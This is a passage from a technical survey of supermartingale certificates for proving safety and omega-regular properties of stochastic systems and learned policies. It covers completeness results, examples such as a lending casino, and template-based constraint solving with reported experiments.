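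For example, the robot with a one-in-a-million chance of slipping on each step from cell 3 almost surely falls eventually, and it has an even chance of having fallen after about 2.5 million steps. Since V₀ is never below the true probability of leaving I, every safety supermartingale for this robot is at least 1 at the start, so the bound 1 − V₀ is at most 0 and therefore useless. A policy that samples its actions can create such a hazard by itself. If it gives a fatal action a small fixed probability in a state it keeps revisiting, it will almost surely take that action eventually.

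A tiny change to a model can therefore reduce the probability of satisfaction from 1 to 0. Tkachev and Abate modify a system so that at each step, with probability δ, it jumps to a random state that may lie outside the safe set. This changes every one-step probability by at most δ, but the probability of staying in the safe set forever becomes 0 from every starting state, even where it was 1.

They also show that the probability of staying in the safe set forever is positive from some state exactly when the set has an absorbing subset, meaning a non-empty part that the system cannot leave. This result assumes that the safe set is closed and bounded and that the next state's distribution varies continuously with the current state. For the linear system x′ = 0.5x + w with noise w between −0.1 and 0.1, the interval from −1 to 1 has the absorbing subset from −0.2 to 0.2. With normally distributed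 noise, the interval has no absorbing subset, because every step can carry x out of any bounded interval.

### Limited time and shrinking risk

One remedy is to specify safety for a fixed number of steps N. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) does this by relaxing the supermartingale condition. A simple version lets the expected value of V₀ rise by at most c per step. Adding c to V₀ for each remaining step gives a non-negative supermartingale that starts at V₀(s₀) + cN, so the system leaves I within N steps with probability at most V₀(s₀) + cN.

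For the robot that can slip, let V₀ be 1 on the stairs and 0 elsewhere. Its expected value rises by at most one millionth per step, so the robot falls within 10,000 steps with probability at most 1%. A better function accounts for the robot being in cell 3 only 3/11 of the time. It is still 1 on the stairs, but in millionths it is 12/11 in cell 3, 0 in cell 2, 9/22 in cell 1 and 9/11 in cell 0. In cell 3 the expected next value is at most 1 + (1/3)(12/11) = 15/11 millionths, a rise of 3/11, which is also the rise in the other cells. The bound for 10,000 steps becomes 0.273%, close to the true value of about 0.272%.

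V₀ can also depend on the number of steps left. The best choice is then the exact probability of leaving I in the remaining time, which can be computed backwards from the last step. For continuous states, grid methods approximate this probability, but Tkachev and Abate point out that their error bounds grow in proportion to N. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) notes that some other finite-time conditions require a bounded function, which excludes every non-constant polynomial if the safe set is unbounded. For continuous-time systems, *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that a suitable polynomial exists whenever the system is safe with a strict margin.

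A specification can also end when the task does instead of at a fixed time. If the robot parks permanently after 100 jobs and each job includes an average of 1.5 steps from cell 3, the probability that it falls before finishing is at most 0.015%.

A guarantee over infinite time is possible if the risk shrinks quickly enough. Suppose the robot falls in round k with probability 0.01/k², perhaps because the operator keeps improving the floor. These probabilities add up to about 0.016, so with probability at least 0.98 the robot never falls. The safety supermartingale is the sum of the risks in the remaining rounds. If the risk in round k is 0.01/k instead, the sum is infinite. The robot survives the first 1,000 rounds with probability 0.93, but it almost surely falls eventually.

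Risk can also shrink because the system moves away from the danger. In the walk with upward drift, let the danger be the state 0. Then V₀(x) = (49/51)ˣ is a safety supermartingale for the set x > 0, since 0.51 · (49/51) + 0.49 · (51/49) = 1. V₀(x) is also the exact probability of ever reaching 0 from x, so the walk avoids 0 forever with probability 0.33 from x = 10 and 0.98 from x = 100, although it can step down at any time.

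## When a certificate is sure to exist

The rules so far are sound, so a certificate always implies its property. A rule is complete if, conversely, every system with the property has a certificate. Büchi ranking functions are complete for specifications with a deterministic Büchi automaton if each state has finitely many successors. Streett supermartingales are not complete. For instance, the fair random walk in the endless corridor almost surely returns to the dock infinitely often but has no Streett supermartingale.

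### The lending casino

Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) use a casino to illustrate the problem. The casino gives each gambler 1 dollar and then tosses a fair coin for 1 dollar per round. A gambler whose wealth drops below zero can borrow without limit, but the coin then favours the house until he is solvent again. Suppose he wins each round with probability 0.4 while he is in debt. The casino wants to know whether he will eventually be in debt forever. The Streett pair (A, B) expresses this property when A contains every wealth of 0 or more and B is empty.

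With probability one, the gambler eventually falls into debt and stays there. Let q be the probability that a fair walk ever gets one dollar below its present value. Either it loses the first toss, or it wins and then has to come down by two dollars, so q = 1/2 + q²/2. The only solution is q = 1, so a solvent gambler always falls into debt. In debt, let r be the probability of ever getting one dollar above the present value. Then r = 0.4 + 0.6r², which has the solutions 1 and 2/3. The walk drifts downwards, so r = 2/3. Each time the gambler falls into debt, he therefore has a 1/3 chance of staying there forever, and on average he gets out twice.

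But the fair walk takes infinitely long on average to run out of money. Suppose the expected number of rounds until it is one dollar lower were finite, say m. The first round is a win with probability 1/2, and the walk must then fall two dollars, which takes 2m rounds on average. So m = 1 + (1/2) · 2m = 1 + m, which is impossible. By the soundness proof for Streett supermartingales, the expected number of visits to A before B is at most W(s)/ε. Every round that starts with money left is a visit to A, so W would have to be infinite.

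Any house edge, however small, removes the difficulty. If a solvent gambler lost each round with probability 0.5001, he would need 5,000 rounds on average to lose a dollar. He would spend an average of 20,000 rounds solvent before going into debt for good, and a Streett supermartingale would exist.

### The exact criterion

Kura and Unno prove that a Streett supermartingale for (A, B), without the original cap on its rise at B, exists if and only if the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B is finite from every state in I.

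The soundness proof gives one direction. For the other, let W(s) be the expected number of visits to A before reaching B, starting from s and counting s itself if it is in A, and let W be 0 on B. In a state of A outside B, W equals 1 for the present visit plus the average of W over the successors, so it falls by exactly 1 in expectation. In a state outside both sets, W equals the average over the successors, so its expected change is 0. W therefore satisfies the conditions of the rule with ε = 1. The argument also works on continuous state spaces.

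The specification requires only that the number of visits be finite with probability one. On a finite chain the two requirements are equivalent, because the probability of more than n visits shrinks exponentially with n. The rule is therefore incomplete only for infinite chains.

### Lists and distributions as values

Kura and Unno also study stronger certificates, whose values are not single numbers. Each row of this table covers strictly more systems than the row above it.

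| Certificate | Value in each state | New example |
|---|---|---|
| Original Streett supermartingale, with capped rise on B | a number | |
| Streett supermartingale without the cap | a number | ever longer countdowns |
| Lexicographic Streett supermartingale | a list of numbers | a jump with infinite expectation outside B |
| Distribution-valued Streett supermartingale | a probability distribution | the fair random walk |

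In a lexicographic certificate, each state of A outside B must have some component that falls by at least 1 on average while no earlier component rises. Later components may change in any way. In states outside both sets, it is also enough that no component rises.

An example is the earlier corridor, where jobs take the robot to cell 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected distance is infinite. This time B is cell 1 instead of the dock, and A contains all cells from 2 upwards. The dock is in neither set, so W may not rise there, but the expected number of visits to A from the dock is infinite. The lexicographic certificate has the value (1, 0) at the dock and (0, n − 1) in cell n. When the robot leaves the dock, the first component falls, so the second may rise by any amount. The second then falls by 1 per step until the robot reaches cell 1.

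Lists of numbers still cannot certify the fair walk. Let W be a non-negative function on the cells that never rises in expectation outside the dock, and let its slope at n be W(n + 1) − W(n). The slope never increases with n, and it cannot become negative, because W would then eventually drop below zero. For W to fall by 1 on average in some cell, the slope must decrease by 2 there, which can happen in only finitely many cells. The first component of a lexicographic certificate therefore covers only finitely many cells. Beyond the last of them, the same argument applies to the second component, and so on. A finite list thus covers only finitely many cells, but A contains infinitely many.

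Distribution-valued certificates are complete. They assign to each state s a probability distribution D(s) over the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, as an upper estimate of the number of visits to A before B. One distribution lies below another if, for every n, it gives no more probability to values of n or above. For each state s outside B, the average of the successors' distributions, with 1 added to the count if s is in A, must lie below D(s). The true distribution of the number of visits then also lies below D(s), and since D(s) gives no probability to infinity, the number of visits is almost surely finite. Conversely, if the specification holds with probability one from every state, the true distributions themselves meet these conditions.

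For the fair walk in cell 1, this distribution gives probability 1/2 to one step, 1/8 to three steps, 1/16 to five and 5/128 to seven. The probabilities add up to 1 even though the mean number of steps is infinite. A certificate needs such an infinite sequence for every cell, and Kura and Unno know of no algorithm that searches for certificates of this kind.

Their tool searches for the three simpler kinds of certificate. On nine small test problems, with linear formulas and invariants supplied by hand, it found lexicographic certificates for all nine, uncapped Streett supermartingales for eight, and capped ones for five.

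### A chance of progress instead of average progress

The fair walk makes no progress on average, but each step has a 1/2 chance of bringing it closer to the dock. Proof rules for almost-sure termination use such chances to prove that a system reaches a target with probability one, even if the expected time is infinite.

*A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (McIver, Morgan and colleagues, 2017) lets both the size and the probability of a decrease depend on the current value of the function. The function W is 0 on the target and positive elsewhere, and it never rises in expectation before reaching the target. From a state where W = r, it must also fall by at least d(r) with probability at least p(r), where d and p are positive functions that never increase as r grows. For the fair walk, W(n) = n works with d = 1 and p = 1/2.

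To see why the rule is sound, suppose W starts at v, and let H be any level above v. By the maximal inequality, the probability that W ever reaches H is at most v/H. While W is between 0 and H, each step lowers it by at least d(H) with probability at least p(H). If k is at least H/d(H), then k such falls in a row bring W to 0. So from any point between 0 and H, W reaches 0 within k steps with probability at least p(H)ᵏ, which means it almost surely reaches 0 or H eventually. The system therefore misses the target with probability at most v/H. Since H can be arbitrarily large, this probability is zero.

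*Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2024) gives another version, which uses two functions. W again never rises in expectation, and U takes whole-number values. For every level r, U must be bounded on the states where W ≤ r, and in each of those states outside the target it must fall with probability at least some εᵣ > 0. W makes it unlikely that the system reaches states where U is large or rarely falls. An older rule used only a bounded U with one fixed probability of falling. That is enough for finite systems but not for the fair walk. It would imply that the robot has at least some fixed chance of docking within a fixed number of steps from every cell, but from cell n it needs at least n steps.

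The version with two functions is complete if the state space is countable, so that we can list the states as s₁, s₂, s₃, …. Suppose the system almost surely reaches the target from every state. Let U(s) be the smallest number of steps in which it can reach the target from s, and let e(n, s) be the probability that, starting from s, it visits a state beyond sₙ on the list before it reaches the target. A run that reaches the target visits only finitely many states on the way, so e(n, s) tends to 0 as n grows.

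Now choose numbers n₁ < n₂ < … such that e(nⱼ, s) is at most 2⁻ʲ for each of the first j states on the list. Outside the target, let

W(s) = 1 + e(n₁, s) + e(n₂, s) + e(n₃, s) + …

and let W be 0 on the target. The sum is finite for every state, and none of its terms rises in expectation before the target. A state far down the list lies beyond many of the nⱼ, each of which contributes 1 to the sum, so W ≤ r holds in only finitely many states. Among finitely many states, U has a largest value and the probability that it falls has a smallest one, which is positive. All the conditions therefore hold.

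### Absorbing regions

Termination is a single event, whereas a Streett pair concerns the whole infinite run. Abate and Ichtchenko connect the two by adding a region J from which the system may never return to A. For a pair (A, B), they require sets I and J with these properties:

- J lies inside I and outside A.
- For some γ < 1, the probability of ever returning to A is at most γ from every state in J.
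- From every state in I, the system almost surely visits B, J or a state outside I at some later step.

If there are several pairs, they share the same I, but each has its own J. The probability that the system satisfies the specification is then at least the probability that it never leaves I.

In the casino, I contains every possible wealth and J contains all the debts. From any debt, the gambler's probability of becoming solvent again is at most 2/3, and if he does, he always gets back into debt. Since he can never leave I, he satisfies the specification with probability one.

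The soundness proof uses Orey's theorem. If, from every state in A, the probability of later visiting B is at least some δ > 0, then a run almost surely visits A only finitely often or B infinitely often. This theorem cannot prove the casino's specification on its own, because B is empty and the probability of visiting it is zero. Abate and Ichtchenko therefore apply it with A replaced by the part of A inside I, and B replaced by the union of B, J and the states outside I. A run that stays in I and visits A infinitely often then almost surely visits B or J infinitely often.

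We must still rule out that such a run visits J infinitely often but B only finitely often. Along almost every run, the probability of returning to A from the current state converges to 1 if the run visits A infinitely often, and to 0 otherwise. This probability is at most γ at each visit to J, so infinitely many visits would prevent it from converging to 1. The run would then visit A only finitely often, contrary to the assumption. It must therefore visit B infinitely often, as the pair requires.

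For the robot that starts on a ramp, let I again contain the ramp and cells 0 to 3. For GF dock, J can be empty, because the robot almost surely reaches the dock or the stairs from every state in I. For G not-stairs, J can contain cells 0 to 3, because the robot never reaches the stairs from those cells. The theorem gives the exact probability, 0.95.

In 1978, Mertens, Samuel-Cahn and Zamir gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a countable chain to visit a set infinitely often, according to Abate and Ichtchenko. The conditions assume that every state can reach every other, which usually fails in the product with an automaton, for instance when the automaton has a rejecting state that it cannot leave.

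### Why suitable regions exist

Conversely, Abate and Ichtchenko prove that such regions exist whenever the specification holds. Suppose first that almost every run that stays in a set I satisfies the specification. Let J contain the states of I outside A from which the system returns to A with probability at most 1/2. Any other threshold strictly between 0 and 1 would also work.

A run that stays in I almost surely visits B infinitely often or A only finitely often. In the second case, the probability of returning to A converges to 0, so it eventually stays below 1/2, and from then on the run is in J. Every run therefore almost surely visits B, J, or a state outside I, so the third condition holds.

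To find I, let P(s) be the probability that the system satisfies the specification when it starts in s. Whether a run satisfies the Streett pairs depends only on what happens infinitely often, so its first n steps have no influence. After n steps, the probability that the run will satisfy the specification is therefore P(sₙ), where sₙ is the current state. By Lévy's 0-1 law, this probability almost surely converges to 1 on the runs that satisfy the specification and to 0 on the others.

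Suppose the specification holds with probability one, and let I be the set of states with P(s) = 1. P(s) is the average of P over the possible next states, and P is never larger than 1, so P(s) can equal 1 only if P is almost surely 1 at the next state. The system therefore almost surely never leaves I. On a run that stays in I, P(sₙ) is always 1, so it doesn't converge to 0, and almost every such run satisfies the specification.

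If the specification holds with a smaller probability, let I be the set of states with P(s) ≥ c for some small c > 0. Again P(sₙ) cannot converge to 0 on a run that stays in I. But the proof doesn't count runs that satisfy the specification after passing through states where P is below c. On almost every satisfying run, P(sₙ) converges to 1 and is never 0, so it has a positive lower bound, and the run stays in I if c is below that bound. By making c small enough, we can therefore bring the probability of staying in I as close as we like to the true probability.

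A gap can remain, as it does for the random walk that goes up with probability 0.51 and stops for good at 0. For GF(x = 0), P(x) is (49/51)ˣ, so the set where P(x) ≥ c consists of the numbers 0 to y − 1 for some y. We used these sets earlier, and their lower bounds come as close as we like to the true value but never reach it. An unbounded set would not help, because it would contain runs that drift upwards forever and violate the specification.

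### What the new certificates prove

Each condition of the decomposition becomes a condition on real-valued functions. A safety supermartingale V₀ bounds the probability of leaving I. For each pair, a second function V bounds the probability of returning to A. V has to be at least 1 on A, at most 1 − δ on J for some δ > 0, and must not rise in expectation outside A. A termination rule covers the third condition. With the version that uses W and U, a specification with k pairs needs 3k + 1 functions. These are the functions for the casino, where x is the gambler's wealth:

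| Function | Solvent (x ≥ 0) | In debt (x < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| V₀ | 0 | 0 |
| V | 1 | (2/3) to the power of the debt |
| W and U | x + 1 | 0 |

While the gambler is in debt, V equals his probability of ever becoming solvent again and is unchanged in expectation. For example, with a debt of 1 dollar, V is 2/3 and its expected next value is 0.4 · 1 + 0.6 · 4/9 = 2/3. While he is solvent, W is also unchanged in expectation, and U falls with probability 1/2.

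On a countable state space, these certificates are complete for every omega-regular property that holds with probability one. For a property that holds with probability p, they can prove a lower bound of p − ε on that probability for every ε > 0. Abate and Ichtchenko describe them as the first real-valued supermartingale certificates with these guarantees.

The decomposition and the rules for V₀ and V are complete on general state spaces, including continuous ones. Only the termination rules depend on countability. For example, the proof above chooses the numbers nⱼ by going through a list of the states, and an uncountable space has no such list. The rule may still be complete there, but showing this would require a different proof.

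A rule for almost-sure termination that is complete on general state spaces would close this gap, because the decomposition would extend it to all omega-regular properties. *Formal Reasoning about Performance Models* (2026) gives rules for almost-sure reachability in general Markov processes and describes them as sound and complete. If they are complete on uncountable state spaces, such a rule may already exist.

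The open question matters less than it may seem for policies with continuous states, because a certificate exists in either of two cases. If the expected number of visits to A before B is finite, an ordinary Streett supermartingale exists on any state space. If it is infinite, a distribution-valued certificate exists.

It is also an open question whether the decomposition extends to MDPs whose policy is not fixed. The question does not arise for a trained policy with known probabilities, but it does arise when one searches for a policy and a proof together or treats part of the environment as an adversary.

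### Shrinking falls and negative values

In July 2026, Takisaka and colleagues relaxed the Streett rule differently, keeping a single function W for each pair. On A outside B, W must fall on average by c(W) instead of by a fixed ε. The function c is positive and never increases, so the required fall can shrink as W grows. Kenyon-Roberts and Ong introduced this condition in 2021 for termination proofs.

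The rule remains sound. Before the next visit to B, W is a non-negative supermartingale, so it almost surely converges to a finite number. On such a run W is bounded, so c(W) stays above a positive number. If the run visited A infinitely often, the decreases in W would add up to infinity. This has probability zero, because their expected total is at most the starting value of W.

This relaxation is enough for the lending casino. Let W be 1 + √(x + 1) when the gambler has x ≥ 0 dollars, and 2·(2/3)^d when he owes d dollars. While he is in debt, the expected value of W stays the same. While he is solvent, it falls, because the square root flattens as x grows, so a loss lowers W by more than a win raises it. The expected fall is 0.126 at 0 dollars and only 0.000125 at 99 dollars, but it is always at least 1/(8W³), which meets the condition. The function √n works the same way for the fair walk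 in the corridor. Takisaka and colleagues prove that the rule is sound, but they have no completeness theorem for it.

They mainly want to permit negative values, so that simple formulas can be used. In one of their examples, a program repeatedly adds 1 to y and then subtracts y from x, for as long as x ≥ 0. The obvious ranking function is x, but the last subtraction can take it far below zero. The function max(x + 1, 0) avoids negative values but is not a polynomial, so a search restricted to polynomials cannot find it.

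Under the weaker rule, W must be non-negative only in states that are in A but not in B. It may be negative in states outside both sets if it almost surely stays negative at the next step, and it is unconstrained on B. The rule is unsound in general, but Takisaka and colleagues prove it sound for polynomials if the program draws its random values suitably.

Their proof replaces W by a small power of its positive part, which is never negative. Taking the power also makes the falls smaller where W is large, so the proof needs the rule with shrinking falls. The proof separately handles states from which W is likely to become negative. If a run visited them infinitely often, W would almost surely become negative again and again, which cannot happen on a run that violates the pair.

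Allowing negative values considerably improves automatic search. Takisaka and colleagues took programs with temporal specifications from an existing collection and added either random skips or bounded noise to make 170 test problems. The search for non-negative lexicographic certificates solved 88. Two versions that allowed negative values solved 128 and 122, or 134 between them. All three searches required the certificate to fall by a fixed amount, so the improvement came entirely from the weaker condition on negative values.

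### Existence and discovery

The completeness proofs do not provide a method for finding certificates. They define I by the probability of satisfying the specification and J by the probability of returning to A, the kind of quantities a verifier is trying to bound. These probabilities have short formulas in the casino example, but there is usually no reason to expect such formulas for a neural network policy in a continuous environment.

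For some programs, a certificate exists but has no finite description that a computer can check. This happens with the specification that an ordinary program without random steps never halts. Under a complete rule, a certificate for this specification exists exactly when the program runs forever. If every such certificate had a finite description that a computer could check, one could run the program while testing all possible descriptions one after another. Either the program would halt or a valid certificate would turn up, so this procedure would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

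The complete rules are also difficult to automate in practice because the search has more to find. The Streett rule has one constant ε, while the termination condition on W and U requires a bound on U and a probability εᵣ for every level r. The search must also produce the regions I and J. Abate and Ichtchenko leave automating the complete rules to future work.

When a search for a Streett supermartingale fails, the specification may be false, the expected number of visits may be infinite, or a certificate may exist but not in the form the search allowed. A complete rule eliminates only the second possibility.

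## Finding certificates with templates and constraint solvers

A computer cannot search through all functions on the states, so it searches only those that fit a template, which is a formula with unknown coefficients, such as C(x) = ax + b. If some values of a and b satisfy every condition of a proof rule, the resulting function is a certificate. Abate and colleagues use templates to find Streett supermartingales, and they trace the technique to work by Colón and Sipma in 2001 and 2002 on ranking functions for ordinary programs.

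### From conditions to constraints

Akshay and colleagues search for distributional certificates in four steps, and the tools for the other certificates work in much the same way. They first build the product of the system and the automaton, and then write down templates for the ranking function and the invariant. For the three-state chain, the ranking function is a weighted sum of three masses plus a constant, so it has four unknown coefficients for each automaton state. An invariant that consists of a single inequality adds four more for each automaton state, so two automaton states give 16 unknowns in total.

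The third step substitutes the templates into the rule's conditions. The resulting constraints always have the same form: there exist coefficients such that, in every state where certain inequalities hold, another also holds. The fourth step solves these constraints.

Conditions on supermartingales also contain an expected value, which the algorithm must turn into an ordinary formula. For polynomials, it needs only the averages of the noise w and of w², w³ and so on. In the noisy linear system x′ = 0.5x + w, for example, the expected next value of x² is 0.25x² + x·E[w] + E[w²] = 0.25x² + 1/300.

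If the automaton can choose between several moves, the conclusion contains an "or". Chatterjee and colleagues rewrite "if P, then Q₁ or Q₂" as "if P and not Q₁, then Q₂". They then split the result into implications that each conclude with a single inequality.

The main obstacle is that a certificate's conditions must hold for all states, which amounts to infinitely many constraints. General procedures can solve formulas over the real numbers that combine "there exist" with "for all", but they are practical only for small problems. The tools therefore remove the "for all" before solving.

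### Farkas' lemma

Farkas' lemma does this for linear inequalities. If some linear inequalities have a common solution, another linear inequality follows from them exactly when one can derive it by multiplying the original inequalities by non-negative numbers, adding the results and, if necessary, increasing the constant on the right.

Take the vehicle that moves 0.5 metres towards its dock at each step while the floor shifts it by w, where w is between −0.3 and 0.3. With the template C(x) = ax + b, the required fall of 1 outside the dock area is a(x − 0.5 + w) + b ≤ ax + b − 1, which simplifies to aw ≤ 0.5a − 1. This must follow from w ≤ 0.3 and −w ≤ 0.3. Multiplying these two inequalities by z₁ and z₂ and adding them gives (z₁ − z₂)w ≤ 0.3z₁ + 0.3z₂. The condition therefore holds for all w exactly when there are z₁, z₂ ≥ 0 with

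z₁ − z₂ = a,
0.3z₁ + 0.3z₂ ≤ 0.5a − 1.

The variable w no longer appears. With z₂ = 0, the second line becomes 0.3a ≤ 0.5a − 1, so a must be at least 5. Choosing a = 5 and b = 0 gives C(x) = 5x, the certificate used earlier for this vehicle.

In general, if the premises are Ay ≤ r and the conclusion is c·y ≤ d, the lemma replaces "for all y" with "there is z ≥ 0 with Aᵀz = c and r·z ≤ d". If the premises contradict each other, the implication holds trivially, and some multipliers combine the premises into an impossible inequality. In the noisy linear system, for example, one condition concerns states in q1 with x ≥ 1, but the invariant at q1 requires x ≤ 0.9. Adding x ≤ 0.9 and −x ≤ −1 gives 0 ≤ −0.1.

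The constraints for the vehicle are linear in all the unknowns because the premises contain only known numbers. An unknown invariant changes this. Suppose the invariant is x ≥ m, where m is unknown. For a ≥ 0, the condition that ax + b is non-negative on the invariant becomes am + b ≥ 0, in which two unknowns multiply each other. For systems and templates that are piecewise linear, Abate and colleagues distinguish these cases:

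| Known in advance | Unknown | Resulting problem |
|---|---|---|
| policy and invariant | supermartingale | linear program |
| invariant | supermartingale and policy | quadratic constraints |
| policy | supermartingale and invariant | polynomial constraints |
| neither | all three | polynomial constraints |

Linear programs are easy to solve even with thousands of unknowns. For the harder problems, the tools use SMT solvers such as Z3, which look for values that satisfy a logical combination of constraints.

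### Polynomial certificates

Adding linear inequalities only produces linear inequalities, so nonlinear polynomials need stronger theorems. For example, to prove that 1 + x − x² is positive for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, we can multiply the premises x ≥ 0 and 1 − x ≥ 0 to get x(1 − x) ≥ 0, then add 1 to both sides. By Handelman's theorem, such a proof exists for every polynomial that is positive on a bounded region defined by linear inequalities. If each inequality is written as g ≥ 0, the polynomial is a sum of products of the g's with non-negative coefficients.

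The theorem does not extend to polynomials that touch zero. For example, (x − 1/2)² is zero at x = 1/2, but every product of x and 1 − x is positive there, so no sum of such products with non-negative coefficients can equal (x − 1/2)².

Putinar's Positivstellensatz, a theorem about polynomials that are positive on a region, also allows curved boundaries. It uses proofs that multiply each premise by a sum of squares of polynomials, which is never negative, and add one more sum of squares. Such a proof is guaranteed to exist if the polynomial is positive on the region and the premises limit the region's size in a suitable way, for instance by including x² + y² ≤ 100.

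Chatterjee and colleagues demonstrate this on a program with a step that replaces x with x² + 1. With a quadratic template, the ranking function's value after the step is a degree-4 polynomial in x. The algorithm sets this polynomial equal to a combination of the premises, with unknown sums of squares as multipliers. The two sides agree for all x if their coefficients of 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ match, which gives five equations without x. Each term in these equations is a product of at most two unknowns.

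Neither theorem gives a practical limit on the number of products or the degree a proof needs, so a tool has to set its own limits and may miss a proof that exceeds them.

Akshay and colleagues need polynomial constraints for policies that depend on the distribution, because the action probabilities of these policies are quotients of affine functions, such as 1/4 divided by the mass at A in the earlier example. Multiplying out the denominators makes the constraints polynomial, and the algorithm then applies Handelman's theorem. For ordinary memoryless policies, Farkas' lemma is enough.

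### What the search guarantees

Farkas' lemma works in both directions, so the translation loses no solutions. Akshay and colleagues use this to prove relative completeness, meaning that if a memoryless policy has an affine certificate, the algorithm finds one once the invariant template contains enough inequalities. For policies that depend on the distribution, they prove only soundness. Chatterjee and colleagues use Putinar's theorem to prove a similar result for polynomial certificates, provided that the degree is high enough and the theorem's conditions hold.

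After the translation, a solver must decide whether any real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial constraints. This problem is in PSPACE, which means that it can be solved with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, though the running time may still grow exponentially. For the distributional method, the input consists of the MDP, the automaton, the policy and the number of inequalities in the invariant. Henzinger and colleagues, who search for limit-deterministic Büchi supermartingales, prove the same bound for templates of a fixed degree. The number of coefficients depends on the degree. With six state variables, a polynomial of degree 1 has 7 coefficients, one of degree 2 has 28 and one of degree 4 has 210.

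A failed search does not prove that the policy violates the specification, so the tools return "unknown". The solver may have run out of time, or the template may have been too simple. For example, an affine template is too simple for GF(B ≥ 1/4) in the three-state chain with its two-state automaton. The tool of Chatterjee and colleagues can also search for a certificate that the specification is violated, and such a search is also possible for distributional specifications.

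The result of a successful search is easy to check without trusting the solver. Once the coefficients and multipliers are known numbers, the proof is a list of arithmetic identities and inequalities.

### Experiments

The largest of these experiments tests whether removing the "for all" helps. Chatterjee and colleagues took 318 programs without probabilities from two verification competitions and tried to prove or refute four LTL formulas for each, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. For the 287 linear programs, their tool solved 1,040 of 1,148 problems, while Z3 solved only 388 when given the constraints with the "for all" still in place. For the 31 non-linear programs, their tool solved 106 of 124 problems and Z3 solved none. Ultimate LTLAutomizer, an established tool for linear programs, solved slightly more of the linear problems (1,092) but does not support non-linear programs.

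Akshay and colleagues tested their distributional method on 20 tasks, using a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The tool solved all of them with one inequality per automaton state as the invariant. In 12 tasks, the policy was fixed or the model was a Markov chain. Seven of these used a five-state model of PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages, and took between 6 and 137 seconds. A typical specification was that whenever one page has at least 0.2 of the mass, another page eventually does too. Two tasks used a six-state model of how a drug moves through the body and took under 1 second and 102 seconds.

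In five of the other tasks, the tool had to find a policy for a swarm of robots on a grid with walls and slippery cells. At least 90% of the robots had to be in a target cell infinitely often. In two of these tasks, at most 50% were also allowed in a narrow passage at any time. The times for the first specification show how quickly the cost can grow:

| Grid | Unknown coefficients in the templates | Total time |
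|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 62 | 6 seconds |
| 4 × 4 | 121 | 10 seconds |
| 5 × 5 | 198 | 303 seconds |

From the second grid to the third, the number of unknowns rose by about two thirds, but the running time rose thirtyfold. Almost all of that time went into the final solving step. Richer invariants also take longer to find. When the invariant had two inequalities instead of one, the tool finished only 8 of 12 tasks within five minutes.

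The experiments with infinite state spaces used much smaller systems. Abate and colleagues solved 11 tasks in 0.09 to 29 seconds each, mostly random walks and models of room temperature with a single numerical variable. In one task, a room loses heat to surroundings at 280 K, and a random disturbance raises or lowers its temperature by 0.1 K at each step. The task was to find a heating policy of the form αx + β that eventually keeps the temperature x between 292 and 298 K. The solver found α = −1/32, β = 4787/512 and a certificate in about 4 seconds. A direct calculation confirms the result by showing that the temperature settles between about 292.1 and 297.0 K under this policy.

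Two other temperature tasks show how much a known invariant helps. In the first, the solver had to find the policy, the supermartingale and the invariant, which took 23.65 of the total 28.58 seconds. In the second, a fixed cooling rule kept the room below 310 K and the invariant was given. Solving the constraints took 0.03 of the total 4.64 seconds.

However, the policies printed for these two tasks do not satisfy the specification as the paper defines it. The specification requires that if the room is below 292 K infinitely often, it is also above 298 K infinitely often. Under the first policy, the temperature settles between about 281 and 289 K, so it remains below 292 K. Under the second, it is below 292 K infinitely often but never exceeds about 294.5 K. Either the printed policies or the printed definitions must therefore contain an error. The times still indicate how much computation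 the search for an invariant takes.

Henzinger and colleagues used linear templates to solve 11 tasks about one-dimensional random walks, with specifications that hold with a probability below 1. They proved a probability of at least 0.9999 for each task, in 0.35 to 172 seconds. The fastest specification, F(x ≤ 0), is logically equivalent to the slowest, F(x ≤ 0) and F(x ≤ 100), because the second part follows from the first. Solving time therefore depends heavily on how one writes the specification and on the resulting automaton, as well as on how hard the property is to prove.

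Later tools extend template search. Takisaka and colleagues search in stages, using their way of splitting a Streett pair (A, B). If no single function works for the pair, their algorithm looks for one that covers as much of A as possible, then repeats the search for the rest. These functions form a lexicographic certificate. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) applies templates to infinite models with unknown parameters, which is useful when one certificate has to cover many models. For instance, if the corridor robot's wheels grip with probability g, its distance from the dock falls by g per step on average, so the same function works for every g > 0.

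### Verifying a policy or choosing one

The same method can search for a policy and its certificate together. This adds unknowns and usually slows the search, but it can also speed it up. Akshay and colleagues report that, for three specifications on the three-state MDP, the joint search took less time than verifying a given policy. Only one of these comparisons is clear, because in the other two the listed solving time for the joint search exceeds the total time. In that one, verification took 4 seconds and the joint search took less than 1.

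The specification in that case requires the mass at B to stay between 0.332 and 0.334 until the mass at A is exactly 1/4. If each state starts with one third of the mass, the policy that always moves from A to B satisfies the specification after two steps. A policy that moves from A to B with probability 3/4 needs only one step, because the new mass at A is 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4. A solver that can choose the policy may therefore find one with a simpler proof than a given policy would need.

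The times that Henzinger and colleagues report can't be used to compare verification with the joint search. For GF(x ≤ 0), verification took 27 seconds and the joint search took 5, but the two tasks used different random walks.

When a policy has already been trained, a joint search helps only if the operator is willing to replace that policy. The solver searches for any policy that satisfies the specification and does not account for the original policy's training reward.

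### The limit for learned policies

These methods require the system's dynamics and the policy to be affine or polynomial, at least piecewise. Most neural networks either don't have this form or have too many pieces for the methods to be practical. Networks that use smooth functions such as tanh are not polynomial, even piecewise. Networks of rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, are piecewise affine, so Farkas' lemma applies to each piece. But a single layer of 64 such units with six inputs can divide the input space into about 83 million pieces, each of which needs its own constraints.

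Distributional certificates for finite MDPs avoid this problem if the policy depends only on the current state. Running the network once in each state gives all the action probabilities, and the next distribution is a linear function of the current one, however complicated the network is. The number of states becomes the limit instead, and the largest grid in the experiments had only 25 cells.

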